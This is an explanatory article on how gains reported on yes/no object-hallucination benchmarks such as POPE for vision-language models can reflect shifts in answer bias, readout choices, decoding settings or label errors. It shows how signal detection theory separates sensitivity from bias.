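# When gains on yes/no hallucination benchmarks are shifts in answer bias

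## How yes/no hallucination tests work and where answer bias enters

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text, so it can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. These models sometimes report objects that are not in the picture. For example, a model may mention a fork when describing a dining table that has none. Researchers call this object hallucination. It matters most when someone acts on the output, for instance when driving or reading medical images.

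Since 2023, the most common test for object hallucination has been a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and many papers propose methods that raise a model's score on it. A higher score can mean that the model has become better at telling present objects from absent ones, or only that it now answers yes more or less often and the change happened to suit the test.

### From captions to yes/no questions

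The older approach scores a model's free descriptions of an image. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a metric from 2018, compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those in the image. One version gives the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and another gives the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) applied CHAIR to five models and found that the result depended heavily on the wording of the request. When they replaced "Generate a short caption of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image", the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from 14.8% to 30.2% for mPLUG-Owl and from 10.5% to 18.8% for LLaVA, which lost its narrow lead over a third model, MultiModal-GPT. CHAIR also needs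 hand-written rules to find the objects in a caption, and these rules introduce errors.

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests a model with the fixed question "Is there a [object] in the image?" Its 500 photographs come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object, and each contains more than three labelled objects. Each photograph has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so the right answer is yes for exactly half of the 3,000 questions.

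POPE has three splits, which differ in how they choose the absent objects to ask about. The random split picks any objects that the photograph lacks. The popular split uses the three absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset. The adversarial split uses the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph, so a photograph of a laptop and a keyboard without a mouse would probably lead to a question about a mouse. Li, Du and colleagues based the two harder splits on a pattern they had seen in captions, where roughly half of all hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO.

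They reported accuracy, precision (the share of yes answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects that the model finds) and how often each model answered yes. Their main score was F1, which combines precision and recall. The accuracy of the best model, InstructBLIP, fell from 88.73% on the random split to 74.37% on the adversarial one.

Li, Du and colleagues tried four wordings each of POPE and CHAIR on LLaVA to show that POPE was more stable. LLaVA's F1 on POPE stayed between 66.67 and 68.65, while its CHAIR score ranged from 10.5 to 18.8. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because LLaVA answered yes to nearly every POPE question, and a program that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.67 on a balanced test whatever the wording.

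POPE spread quickly anyway. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (Liu, Deng and Zach, 2025) used a version that has 27,000 questions because it adds images from two more datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA. Newer models now have similar, high scores. In *To See or To Please* (2026), seven of nine models passed 85% accuracy on a sample of POPE questions, and the F1 scores of the best six were less than 3 points apart. When scores are this close, a small change in how often a model answers yes can decide the ranking.

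### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Before answering, a model gives every word in its vocabulary a numerical score, called a logit. The yes/no margin is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The answer is "yes" if the margin is above a threshold, such as zero, and "no" if it is below.

Suppose two models answer the same eight questions about a photograph of a dining room. The numbers are invented.

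| Object | In the image? | Margin, model A | Answer, model A | Margin, model B | Answer, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | +7 | Yes | +2 | Yes |
| Table | Yes | +6 | Yes | +1 | Yes |
| Cup | Yes | +3 | Yes | −2 | No |
| Spoon | Yes | +2 | Yes | −3 | No |
| Fork | No | +4 | Yes | −1 | No |
| Bottle | No | +1 | Yes | −4 | No |
| Dog | No | −1 | No | −6 | No |
| Bus | No | −4 | No | −9 | No |

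The hit rate (H), or recall, is the share of questions about present objects to which the model answers yes. It is 100% (4 out of 4) for model A and 50% for model B. The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of questions about absent objects to which the model answers yes, which is 50% for model A and 0% for model B. The yes-rate is the share of all questions to which the model answers yes, which is 75% for model A and 25% for model B.

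Both models answer six of the eight questions correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Model A wrongly answers yes for a fork and a bottle, while model B wrongly answers no for a cup and a spoon. Each of model B's margins is 5 lower than model A's, so the two models rank the eight objects in the same order and are equally good at telling present objects from absent ones. Raising model A's threshold from 0 to 1.5 would change its answer about the bottle to no and increase its accuracy to seven out of eight, without any new information about the dining room.

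The same happens with real models. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports that adding 0.84 to every margin of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter successor to LLaVA, raised its accuracy on POPE's COCO questions from 85.49% to 86.86%.

On a balanced test, two formulas tie these quantities together:

- accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2
- yes-rate = (H + F) / 2

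It follows that the hit rate is H = accuracy + yes-rate − 1/2, and the false-alarm rate is F = yes-rate − accuracy + 1/2. A reader can therefore calculate both rates from any paper that gives accuracy and yes-rate. For example, Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, report that LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 83.6% accuracy on the adversarial split with a yes-rate of 42.6%. When they added a rule that turned every near-tie into a yes, the yes-rate rose to 50.1% and accuracy stayed at 83.6%. By the formulas, the hit rate rose from 76.2% to 83.7% and the false-alarm rate from 9.0% to 16.5%, so the rule added one false alarm for each extra hit.

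The formulas do not apply to unbalanced tests. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) includes both POPE and a set of questions about Pascal VOC photographs, with three absent objects for every present one. A model that always said no would score 75% on the Pascal VOC questions.

Psychologists analyse yes/no judgements with signal detection theory, which has two separate measures. Sensitivity (d′) measures how far apart present and absent objects lie on the model's scale of evidence, and the criterion (c) measures how much evidence it takes for the model to answer yes.

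### Which way models lean

A model can favor one answer even when the test is balanced. When Li, Du and colleagues tested MultiModal-GPT, it said yes to every question in the popular and adversarial splits and so scored exactly 50%. Other models favor yes less strongly, and some favor no. The table gives yes-rates on POPE from several studies, including *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026), which retested the original LLaVA; *HALC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which retested a version of MiniGPT-4; and *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026). The yes-rates for *HALC* are calculated from its accuracy and recall.

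| Model | Study | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (original) | Li, Du and colleagues | 95.4% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| LLaVA (original) | Patil and colleagues | 75.9% | 80.4% | 86.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Li, Du and colleagues | 54.8% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Chen and colleagues | 87.0% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yin and colleagues | 39.2% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Chan and colleagues | 49.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
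| Phi-3.5-Vision | *To See or To Please* | 39.0% | 40.5% | 43.0% |

Yes-rates tend to rise from the random to the adversarial split. Only the absent objects change between splits, so the rise comes from false alarms. In the *RelCheck* experiment, LLaVA's hit rate was 98.2% on all three splits, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 54% to about 74%. The questions became harder, which could explain the increase without any change in the model's threshold for answering yes. A high yes-rate is therefore only a rough sign of answer bias in the strict sense, a lean towards yes or no that does not depend on the image.

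The table also shows large disagreements between studies of the same model. For LLaVA, Li, Du and colleagues looked for the words "yes" and "no" in the replies, whereas Patil and colleagues had a language model sort the replies and used a smaller sample of questions. MiniGPT-4's hit rate is 82 to 83% in the original POPE experiments and 97 to 98% in *HALC*, which used a later version of the model. The most awkward case is LLaVA-1.5-7B, which leans clearly to "no" on COCO photographs in one study and slightly to "yes" on two of the three splits in another. Some of these gaps may come from the readout, the rule that turns a model's output into a recorded yes or no. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) reports that changing only the readout moved LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 on the adversarial split by 6.13 points.

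Answer bias also depends on the dataset. Yin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, which leans toward no on COCO images, said yes to 54.0% of the adversarial questions about GQA images. Chan and colleagues found a wider range for the same model. It said yes to 42% of the questions in MME, a broad test of perception and knowledge, and to 95% in Winoground, where it has to check captions that differ only in word order. Yes is the right answer to half the questions in both. Calling vision-language models "yes-biased" without naming the model, the images and the set-up is therefore too simple.

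### Proposed causes

The most common explanation for the bias toward yes is the training data. *CAST* (2026), a paper on a method for reducing hallucination, repeats a 2023 argument that developers fine-tune these models on datasets in which most instructions are affirmative. If nearly every question is about something in the picture, the model learns that yes is nearly always a safe answer. The idea is plausible, but Chan and colleagues describe earlier references to it as tentative. A direct test would train the same model on different proportions of yes and no answers and compare the results.

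There is better evidence that training data lead to false alarms about particular objects. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 COCO images that are widely used in training. LLaVA-1.5-7B found the object in 95.4% of the original images, but correctly answered no for only 49.0% of the patched ones. Ten of the eleven models in the study said yes too often; the exception was the small Qwen2-VL-2B.

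Li, Zhou and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from the models' internal states whether the object was present. On the covered images, last-layer probes were right 94.92% of the time, compared with 80.79% for the generated answers. They conclude that the information is present inside the model but gets lost in the final step, which converts internal states into words. A misplaced threshold for answering "yes" could produce the same gap, because a probe learns its own threshold during training. The study also supports the claim that a model's tendency to report a television wherever there is a remote control depends on the image. An excess of affirmative answers in training would not by itself explain that tendency.

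Another explanation is the language prior, meaning the tendency of the model's language component to favor some answers before it has any image. Liu and colleagues gave models POPE's GQA questions without the pictures. The yes-rate was already high, which suggests that some of the bias toward yes comes from the text.

Text-only language models do not all lean toward "yes", however. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five of them legal classification tasks, first as a neutral choice between two labels and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no form increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, so this was a preference for the word itself. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*,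 tested 29 models on logical questions with words such as "probably" and "might". Most consistently leaned toward one answer, some toward "yes" and others toward "no". Language priors may well explain why a given model leans, but they do not predict which way every model will lean.

Chan and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the output. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, they moved all attention from the opening part of the prompt, which carries little information, to the image and the question. On HallusionBench, a test with optical illusions and similar puzzles, the yes-rate dropped from 89.8% to 59.6% and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.3%. On MME, where the model already said yes too seldom, the yes-rate also dropped, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. They attribute the difference to the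 kind of task, because recognising a landmark or a film depends more on an overall impression than on fine detail. Simply making the model answer no more often would also raise accuracy on HallusionBench and lower it on MME.

### The methods in dispute

Much of the argument concerns methods that change decoding, the step in which the model uses its scores to pick words. The best known is contrastive decoding, which subtracts the model's scores on a degraded input from its scores on the real one. Yin and colleagues tested a version that adds noise to the image. On POPE's random COCO questions, it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.1% to 88.6% and the yes-rate from 39.2% to 46.4%. On the adversarial GQA questions, where the model already leaned towards yes, it raised the yes-rate from 54.0% to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. They conclude that the method shifts answers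 towards yes and helps only when the model gave too few yes answers before. Among other decoding methods, *HALC* compares the model's output on crops of different sizes, and the method of Liu and colleagues reads the answer from the internal layer with the lowest "energy", a measure of how reliable its scores are.

Steering methods intervene earlier, in the model's internal activations or attention. *CAST* uses captions to guide attention to the image. On the popular split, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's false alarms from 274 to 120 out of 1,500, which the paper presents as a cure for the yes-bias. Hits also fell, from 1,360 to 1,277. Accuracy rose by a little over 2 points, but a stricter threshold for answering yes also reduces both false alarms and hits. Further analysis is needed to determine how much of the gain such a threshold would have produced.

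Preference training changes the model itself by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. Before this training, the models in *VaPR* (2025) favoured yes on NaturalBench, a test with paired images and questions. Afterwards they answered no more often than yes. The paper attributes this to better perception and reasoning, but the reversal would also be expected if training had mainly moved the threshold for answering yes. With each of these methods, the score alone can't show whether the model sees better or only answers differently.

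## Making the baseline comparable: answer extraction, decoding and labels

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it is meaningful only if a paper measured both in the same way. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, the October 2026 study of readouts, collected the F1 scores that six papers give for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial split. The scores range from 73.54 to 82.07, a spread of 8.53 points, and five of the six papers report gains smaller than that. The model was the same each time, so the spread must come from how the papers ran the test.

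### Reading the answer

Language models produce tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. LLaVA-1.5 has four tokens for "yes" and four for "no", because each word can be capitalised or not and can come with or without a space in front. The prompt ends with a label and a colon that mark the start of the model's reply, so the answer comes in the middle of a line. There, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) attaches a space to the front of each word. LLaVA-1.5 therefore answers with the capitalised forms that begin with a space, token 3869 for "Yes" and token 1939 for "No".

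Evaluation code can compare the logits of one "yes" token and one "no" token instead of parsing the generated text. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* examined a version that compares the lowercase forms without a leading space, tokens 3582 and 1217. On 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" 3,893 times and "No" 5,107 times, always with a leading space, so it never produced either token being compared.

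The two-token readout recorded yes whenever the model answered "Yes", but on the adversarial split it also recorded yes for 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers. The object was absent in 660 of these cases, so a correct answer became a false alarm, and present in the other 264, so a miss became a hit. The table compares this readout with one that covers all eight forms, using hit rates, false-alarm rates and accuracies calculated from the study's counts.

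| Readout | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Yes-rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tokens | 78.3% | 12.1% | 45.2% | 83.1% | 82.2 |
| Two tokens | 95.9% | 56.1% | 76.0% | 69.9% | 76.1 |

The second row alone would suggest that LLaVA-1.5 leans heavily towards yes, although the model answered "No" more often than "Yes". The two lowercase tokens do carry some information, since the readout turned 81% of the "No" answers about present objects into yes, but only 50% of those about absent objects. F1 fell less on the other splits, from 85.0 to 79.6 on popular and from 87.1 to 84.0 on random.

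The study then tested four more models. In two of them, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5's token IDs for "yes" and "no" do not represent those words. With all eight of LLaVA-1.5's IDs, F1 fell to zero on both models because the readout recorded no correct yes answers. With only two of the IDs, F1 was close to 66.7, the score for always answering yes. When the code looked up the IDs in each model's own vocabulary, F1 was between 80 and 92 for all five models.

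Extracting the answer from the reply text can also produce errors. For InstructBLIP, searching for the first "yes" or "no" in the reply gave an F1 of 66.7 on every split, compared with 82 to 88 from the logits, because the decoded text did not begin with the answer. Papers also score unclear replies differently. *Instruction Lens Score* (2026) counts a reply that contains "Yes" as a yes and everything else as a no, so an evasive reply about an absent object is scored as correct. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) counts unanswered questions as wrong.

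Even when answers are extracted correctly, the prompt format can change how often a model says yes. On 500 adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B had a yes-rate of 54.6% with LLaVA-1.5's prompt format and 41.4% with its own. The hit rate fell from 91.2% to 78.8% and the false-alarm rate from 18.0% to 4.0%, but F1 only fell from 87.2 to 86.2. Two papers could therefore report almost the same F1 for the same model but opposite answer biases.

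These results do not refute any published gain. None of the six papers states its readout, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* does not infer which one they used. If a paper used the same readout for its method and its baseline, the gain may well be real. The study also used a compressed 4-bit version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which may score differently from the full model. The lowest baseline, 73.54, is below the 76.1 of the faulty readout, so something else probably lowered it. A quick check is to record the first token of the reply for about 100 questions and confirm that the readout covers every token that appears.

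### Sampling or greedy decoding

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which makes longer texts more varied but usually makes one-word answers less accurate. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 80% on each question in a group, and "no" is right for 80% of them. With greedy decoding, the model answers "no" every time and gets 80% right. With sampling, it answers "no" 80% of the time and "yes" 20%, so on average it gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% right.

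Yin and colleagues compared sampling with greedy decoding on POPE's COCO questions. Sampling lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 0.8 to 1.7 points for Qwen-VL. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random split, the yes-rate hardly changed (39.2% with greedy decoding, 39.8% with sampling), but the hit rate fell from 76.3% to 73.4% and the false-alarm rate rose from 2.1% to 6.2%. A method that only removed this randomness would reverse both changes, so it would seem to make the model better at telling present objects from absent ones, and a check for answer bias would not reveal this.

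Contrastive decoding usually includes a rule that removes some of the randomness. Subtracting the scores for a degraded image can push up an absurd word, simply because that word was even less likely with the degraded image. To prevent this, a plausibility constraint keeps a token only if

p(token) ≥ β × p(most likely token),

where both probabilities come from the original image and β is a number between 0 and 1. The method drops all other tokens.

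For the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?", LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no", the right answer, 91.2%. Plain sampling would get this wrong 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12% to stay, so "yes" drops out and sampling always answers "no", as greedy decoding does.

The rule does not always remove one of the two answers. With β = 0.1, if "yes" had 10% and "no" 90%, the cut-off would be 9% and both words would stay. With two candidates, the weaker one drops out only if its probability is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, which corresponds to a yes/no margin of more than 2.3 in either direction. In the token study, the average size of LLaVA-1.5-7B's margin on the adversarial split was 2.07 for hits, 1.48 for correct "no" answers and less than 1 for wrong answers. On many of these questions, a constraint with β =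 0.1 would keep both words and leave the choice to chance.

To find out how much the constraint contributes, Yin and colleagues applied it to ordinary sampling without the contrastive step. They used POPE's GQA questions, where the models' answers were already fairly balanced between yes and no, so a push towards yes would help less. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The contrastive method is the noise-based one, which includes the constraint.

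| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 85.4% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| Sampling with contrastive decoding | 86.6% | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Greedy decoding, no added method | 89.4% | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The constraint alone produced more than 90% of the gain from contrastive decoding on the popular and adversarial splits, and 57% on the random split. For the other two models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL-Chat, the share was between 52% and 93%. The constraint moved the yes-rate by at most 0.7 points, whereas contrastive decoding raised it by 2.5 to 8.4 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain. That fits some of these results, but in others the constraint leaves a third or more of the gain unexplained.

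They also ran a version that adds a negative phrase to the instruction instead of noise to the image. Its accuracy, F1 and yes-rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B were identical to those of the constraint alone on all six COCO and A-OKVQA splits. Either the contrastive step had no net effect on the scores, or the tables contain the same run twice. Under sampling, the constraint alone also improved caption scores.

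The last row of the table matters most for judging a method. Yin and colleagues describe the constraint as making sampling close to greedy decoding, but it closed only 19% to 29% of the gap on these questions. Contrastive decoding with sampling stayed 2.8 to 5.3 points below the unmodified model with greedy decoding, so switching off sampling would have improved the answers to these questions more than adding contrastive decoding did.

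Recent papers still use baselines that appear to use sampling. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives LLaVA-1.5 an accuracy of 83.73% on the random GQA questions with "regular" decoding. This is close to the 83.8% that Yin and colleagues found with sampling and far below their 89.4% with greedy decoding. Three earlier methods in the same comparison score between 86.3% and 86.7%, clearly above the "regular" baseline but below the greedy result. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports that its method improved accuracy by an average of 10.53% over "regular decoding" on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. A greedy baseline would make this gain easier to judge. By contrast, *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) uses greedy decoding by default. In its tests on Qwen3-VL, the established method OPERA lowered average accuracy on COCO questions by 0.27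 points.

Sampling sometimes gives higher accuracy than greedy decoding. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports that sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 0.7 to 0.8 points on all three splits. For VL-Cogito, a model that reasons before it answers, sampling raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points on two splits and lowered it by 2.2 points on the adversarial split. When a model writes out its reasoning first, sampling also changes the reasoning, so the argument about one-word answers no longer applies. The Qwen2.5-VL-7B results are also odd because accuracy was lowest on the random split, normally the easiest.

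For models that answer directly, a new method should at least beat the unmodified model with greedy decoding. If the method needs sampling, the paper should also report results for sampling with the same constraint but without the contrastive step. For reasoning models, averaging several runs with the same settings makes more sense.

### Wrong labels

Even a careful comparison depends on correct labels. POPE takes its labels from COCO's annotators, who sometimes made mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. All three splits share the same questions about present objects, so the table has only one row for them.

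| Original label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, all splits | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Wrong "yes" labels usually involve something similar or related to the object. For example, COCO has a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. Wrong "no" labels mostly come from objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in a salad. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. The popular and adversarial splits have more wrong "no" labels than the random split because they ask about objects that are likely to be in the photograph.

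These errors affect the hit rate much more than the false-alarm rate. A model that answers every clear question correctly and says yes to half of the ambiguous ones would get the following results with the original labels.

| Split | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Yes-rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8% | 1.0% | 42.4% | 91.4% |
| Popular | 83.8% | 4.8% | 44.3% | 89.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 89.0% |

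About 140 of POPE's 1,500 "yes" questions are about objects that are not there, so a perfect model would seem to lean towards no. Models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision have yes-rates of around 40% on COCO questions in some studies, but part of their apparent bias may be correct answers to mislabelled questions. A push towards yes can also raise a model's POPE score for the wrong reason, because the model gets credit for a hit when it falsely reports one of the absent objects.

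This happens in practice. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO scored hits on 1,439 of 1,500 questions. Only about 1,360 of the 1,500 have a correct or ambiguous label, so at least about 78 of the hits were for objects that the two annotators judged absent.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. The table shows five of these models, with rates and F1 scores averaged over the three splits. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published counts, and the ranks are based on F1.

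| Model | Hit rate, old → new | False-alarm rate, old → new | F1, old → new | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% → 99.0% | 14.4% → 13.9% | 90.1 → 91.3 | 1 → 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 86.3% → 95.3% | 5.7% → 5.4% | 89.9 → 94.2 | 3 → 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 95.9% → 99.8% | 20.7% → 20.6% | 88.8 → 88.2 | 11 → 17 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 83.1% → 93.4% | 4.3% → 3.9% | 88.7 → 94.1 | 12 → 2 |
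| PaliGemma2-3B | 79.7% → 90.1% | 2.7% → 2.9% | 87.4 → 92.9 | 14 → 4 |

The models that answered "no" more often gained the most from the new labels. On the old labels, InternVL2.5-26B's hit rate was 10.4 points higher than InternVL2.5-78B's, which outweighed its extra false alarms. On the new labels, its lead in hit rate shrank to 5.6 points, while the difference in false alarms stayed at about 10 points. Under the old labels, many of the larger model's correct "no" answers were scored as misses.

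The splits differ in ways the averages don't show. On the random split, false alarms almost doubled for most models. InternVL2.5-26B's, for example, rose from 60 to 111, because wrong "yes" answers that had counted as hits now counted as errors. On the adversarial split, its false alarms fell from 361 to 317.

The corrected test is no longer balanced. Yes is the right answer to about 42% of the questions on the random split and 44% on the adversarial one. The formulas for the hit and false-alarm rates therefore do not apply, and Neuhaus and Hein warn that accuracy needs careful interpretation. The new labels also reflect the judgement of only two people, and someone else might label the ambiguous cases differently.

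### Do current models differ by more than the label errors?

*Staying VIGILant* (2026) notes that the best models have begun to reach the limit of what POPE can measure. In Ding and Zhang's results, even a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with 2 billion parameters, reached 92.1% accuracy on the random split, 89.1% on the popular split and 87.6% on the adversarial split. Each figure is within 1.4 points of the imaginary perfect model's score. Qwen3-VL-2B still makes real mistakes, but it makes up for them by agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

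*PVFH-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test with misleading questions, quotes POPE accuracies for two larger Qwen3-VL models. *DEEPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, tests several models from 2024 and 2025. The table lists these scores alongside those of Neuhaus and Hein on the original labels. Scores for Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B under greedy decoding are averages over the three splits.

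| Model | POPE score | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 89.6 | Ding and Zhang |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.84 | *PVFH-Bench* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.11 | *PVFH-Bench* |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | *DEEPO* |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.3 ± 0.9 | *DEEPO* |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.1 | *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 82.1 ± 0.6 | *DEEPO* |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.2 | Neuhaus and Hein |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 69.8 ± 1.5 | *DEEPO* |
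| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.7 | Neuhaus and Hein |

The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL differ by 0.27 points. That would be 24 answers on the usual 9,000 COCO questions, about 495 of which have wrong labels. Two models tested against the same wrong labels can still really differ, but the labels give an advantage to whichever model says yes more often to objects that are not there. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels, InternVL2.5-26B went from 1.4 points ahead of InternVL2.5-78B to 2.8 points behind it. A difference of a few points between models with different yes-rates could therefore disappear or reverse. With 3,000 independent questions and an accuracy of 89%, chance alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each photograph has several questions.

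LLaVA-OneVision scores 18.9 points lower in *DEEPO* than in the experiment by Neuhaus and Hein, and InternVL2.5-8B scores 7.1 points lower. Label errors can't explain these gaps, since the higher scores also use the original labels. The choice between accuracy and F1 can't either, because the two differ by less than a point for both models in Neuhaus and Hein's experiment. The cause is more likely to be the prompt, the readout, the decoding or the model version. *DEEPO* reports that its training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 81.3 to 85.8. That 4.5-point gain is well outside the paper's margins of error, but smaller than the 7.1-point gap between the two studies for InternVL2.5-8B.

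Researchers who have kept a model's answers can check the effect of the labels without running the model again. Ding and Zhang did this for their own method, which lets a small model answer first and passes harder questions to a larger one. Among the answers where the small model was confident without zooming in, 234 were wrong by POPE's labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were still clear errors. Most answers in this group were "no", so wrong "yes" labels would affect it more than most groups, and each wrong "yes" label can count three times because the splits share their "yes" questions. The corrected labels increased the method's lead over its closest rival on the adversarial split from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the larger model.

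*Mask What Matters* (2026), a paper on contrastive decoding, uses the corrected labels for its COCO questions, so its scores on them are not comparable with older ones, even for the same model and method. Reporting results with both sets of labels would avoid this problem and show whether a paper's gain depends on errors in the original labels.

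## Splitting a gain into sensitivity and bias

Even when a paper measures its method and its baseline in the same way, its gain may come from higher sensitivity, a shifted criterion, or both. Signal detection theory gives a number for each, which readers can calculate from just the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They can therefore often separate the two in results published for another purpose.

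### Two distributions and a threshold

The classic account of signal detection theory is David Green and John Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Macmillan and Creelman's *Detection theory* (2005) is a standard textbook, and Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) is a shorter introduction with all the formulas.

The theory assumes that every question produces a value on a scale of evidence, and that the answer is yes if this value is above a threshold, called the criterion. For a vision-language model, the yes/no margin can serve as the scale. A large dog in the foreground gives a higher margin than a dog half hidden behind a sofa, so the values for present objects form a distribution. The values for absent objects form another, because a photograph of a keyboard gives more evidence for an absent computer mouse than for an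 absent elephant. If the two distributions overlap, every threshold leads to some errors. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms, and raising it reduces both. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms at once requires reducing the overlap.

Confusing a change in sensitivity with a change in bias can lead to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a work shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in how readily they call an item faulty, so a remedy for failing eyesight or attention would not help. Similarly, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that a language model's wrong answer may come from missing knowledge or from too low a threshold for asserting something, and that an accuracy score does not show which.

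### The formulas

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Suppose that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1, and that their averages lie at −d′/2 for absent objects and +d′/2 for present ones. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then

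- H = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function z reverses Φ, so it turns a rate back into a position on the scale. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Applying z to both equations and then subtracting or adding them gives the standard formulas:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell present objects from absent ones at all. A negative c means it leans towards yes, and a positive c means it leans towards no. Older studies often used another measure of bias, β, but Stanislaw and Todorov note that β changes with d′, while c does not. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to language models that must decide when to act, where a hit means the model acts when it should.

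On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of absent objects that the model correctly rejects:

accuracy = ½ [Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)]

The table shows three thresholds for a d′ of 2. The first is Stanislaw and Todorov's example, and the other two differ from it only in the threshold.

| c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Yes-rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
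| −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 62.1% | 81.2% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| +0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 37.9% | 81.2% |

Accuracy is highest at c = 0, where it equals Φ(d′/2). This ceiling is about 69% for a d′ of 1, 84% for 2 and 93% for 3. If a method raises accuracy above the baseline's ceiling, a change in bias alone cannot explain the gain, as long as the assumptions hold. If accuracy stays below the ceiling, the gain could come from bias or sensitivity, and telling which requires comparing d′ before and after.

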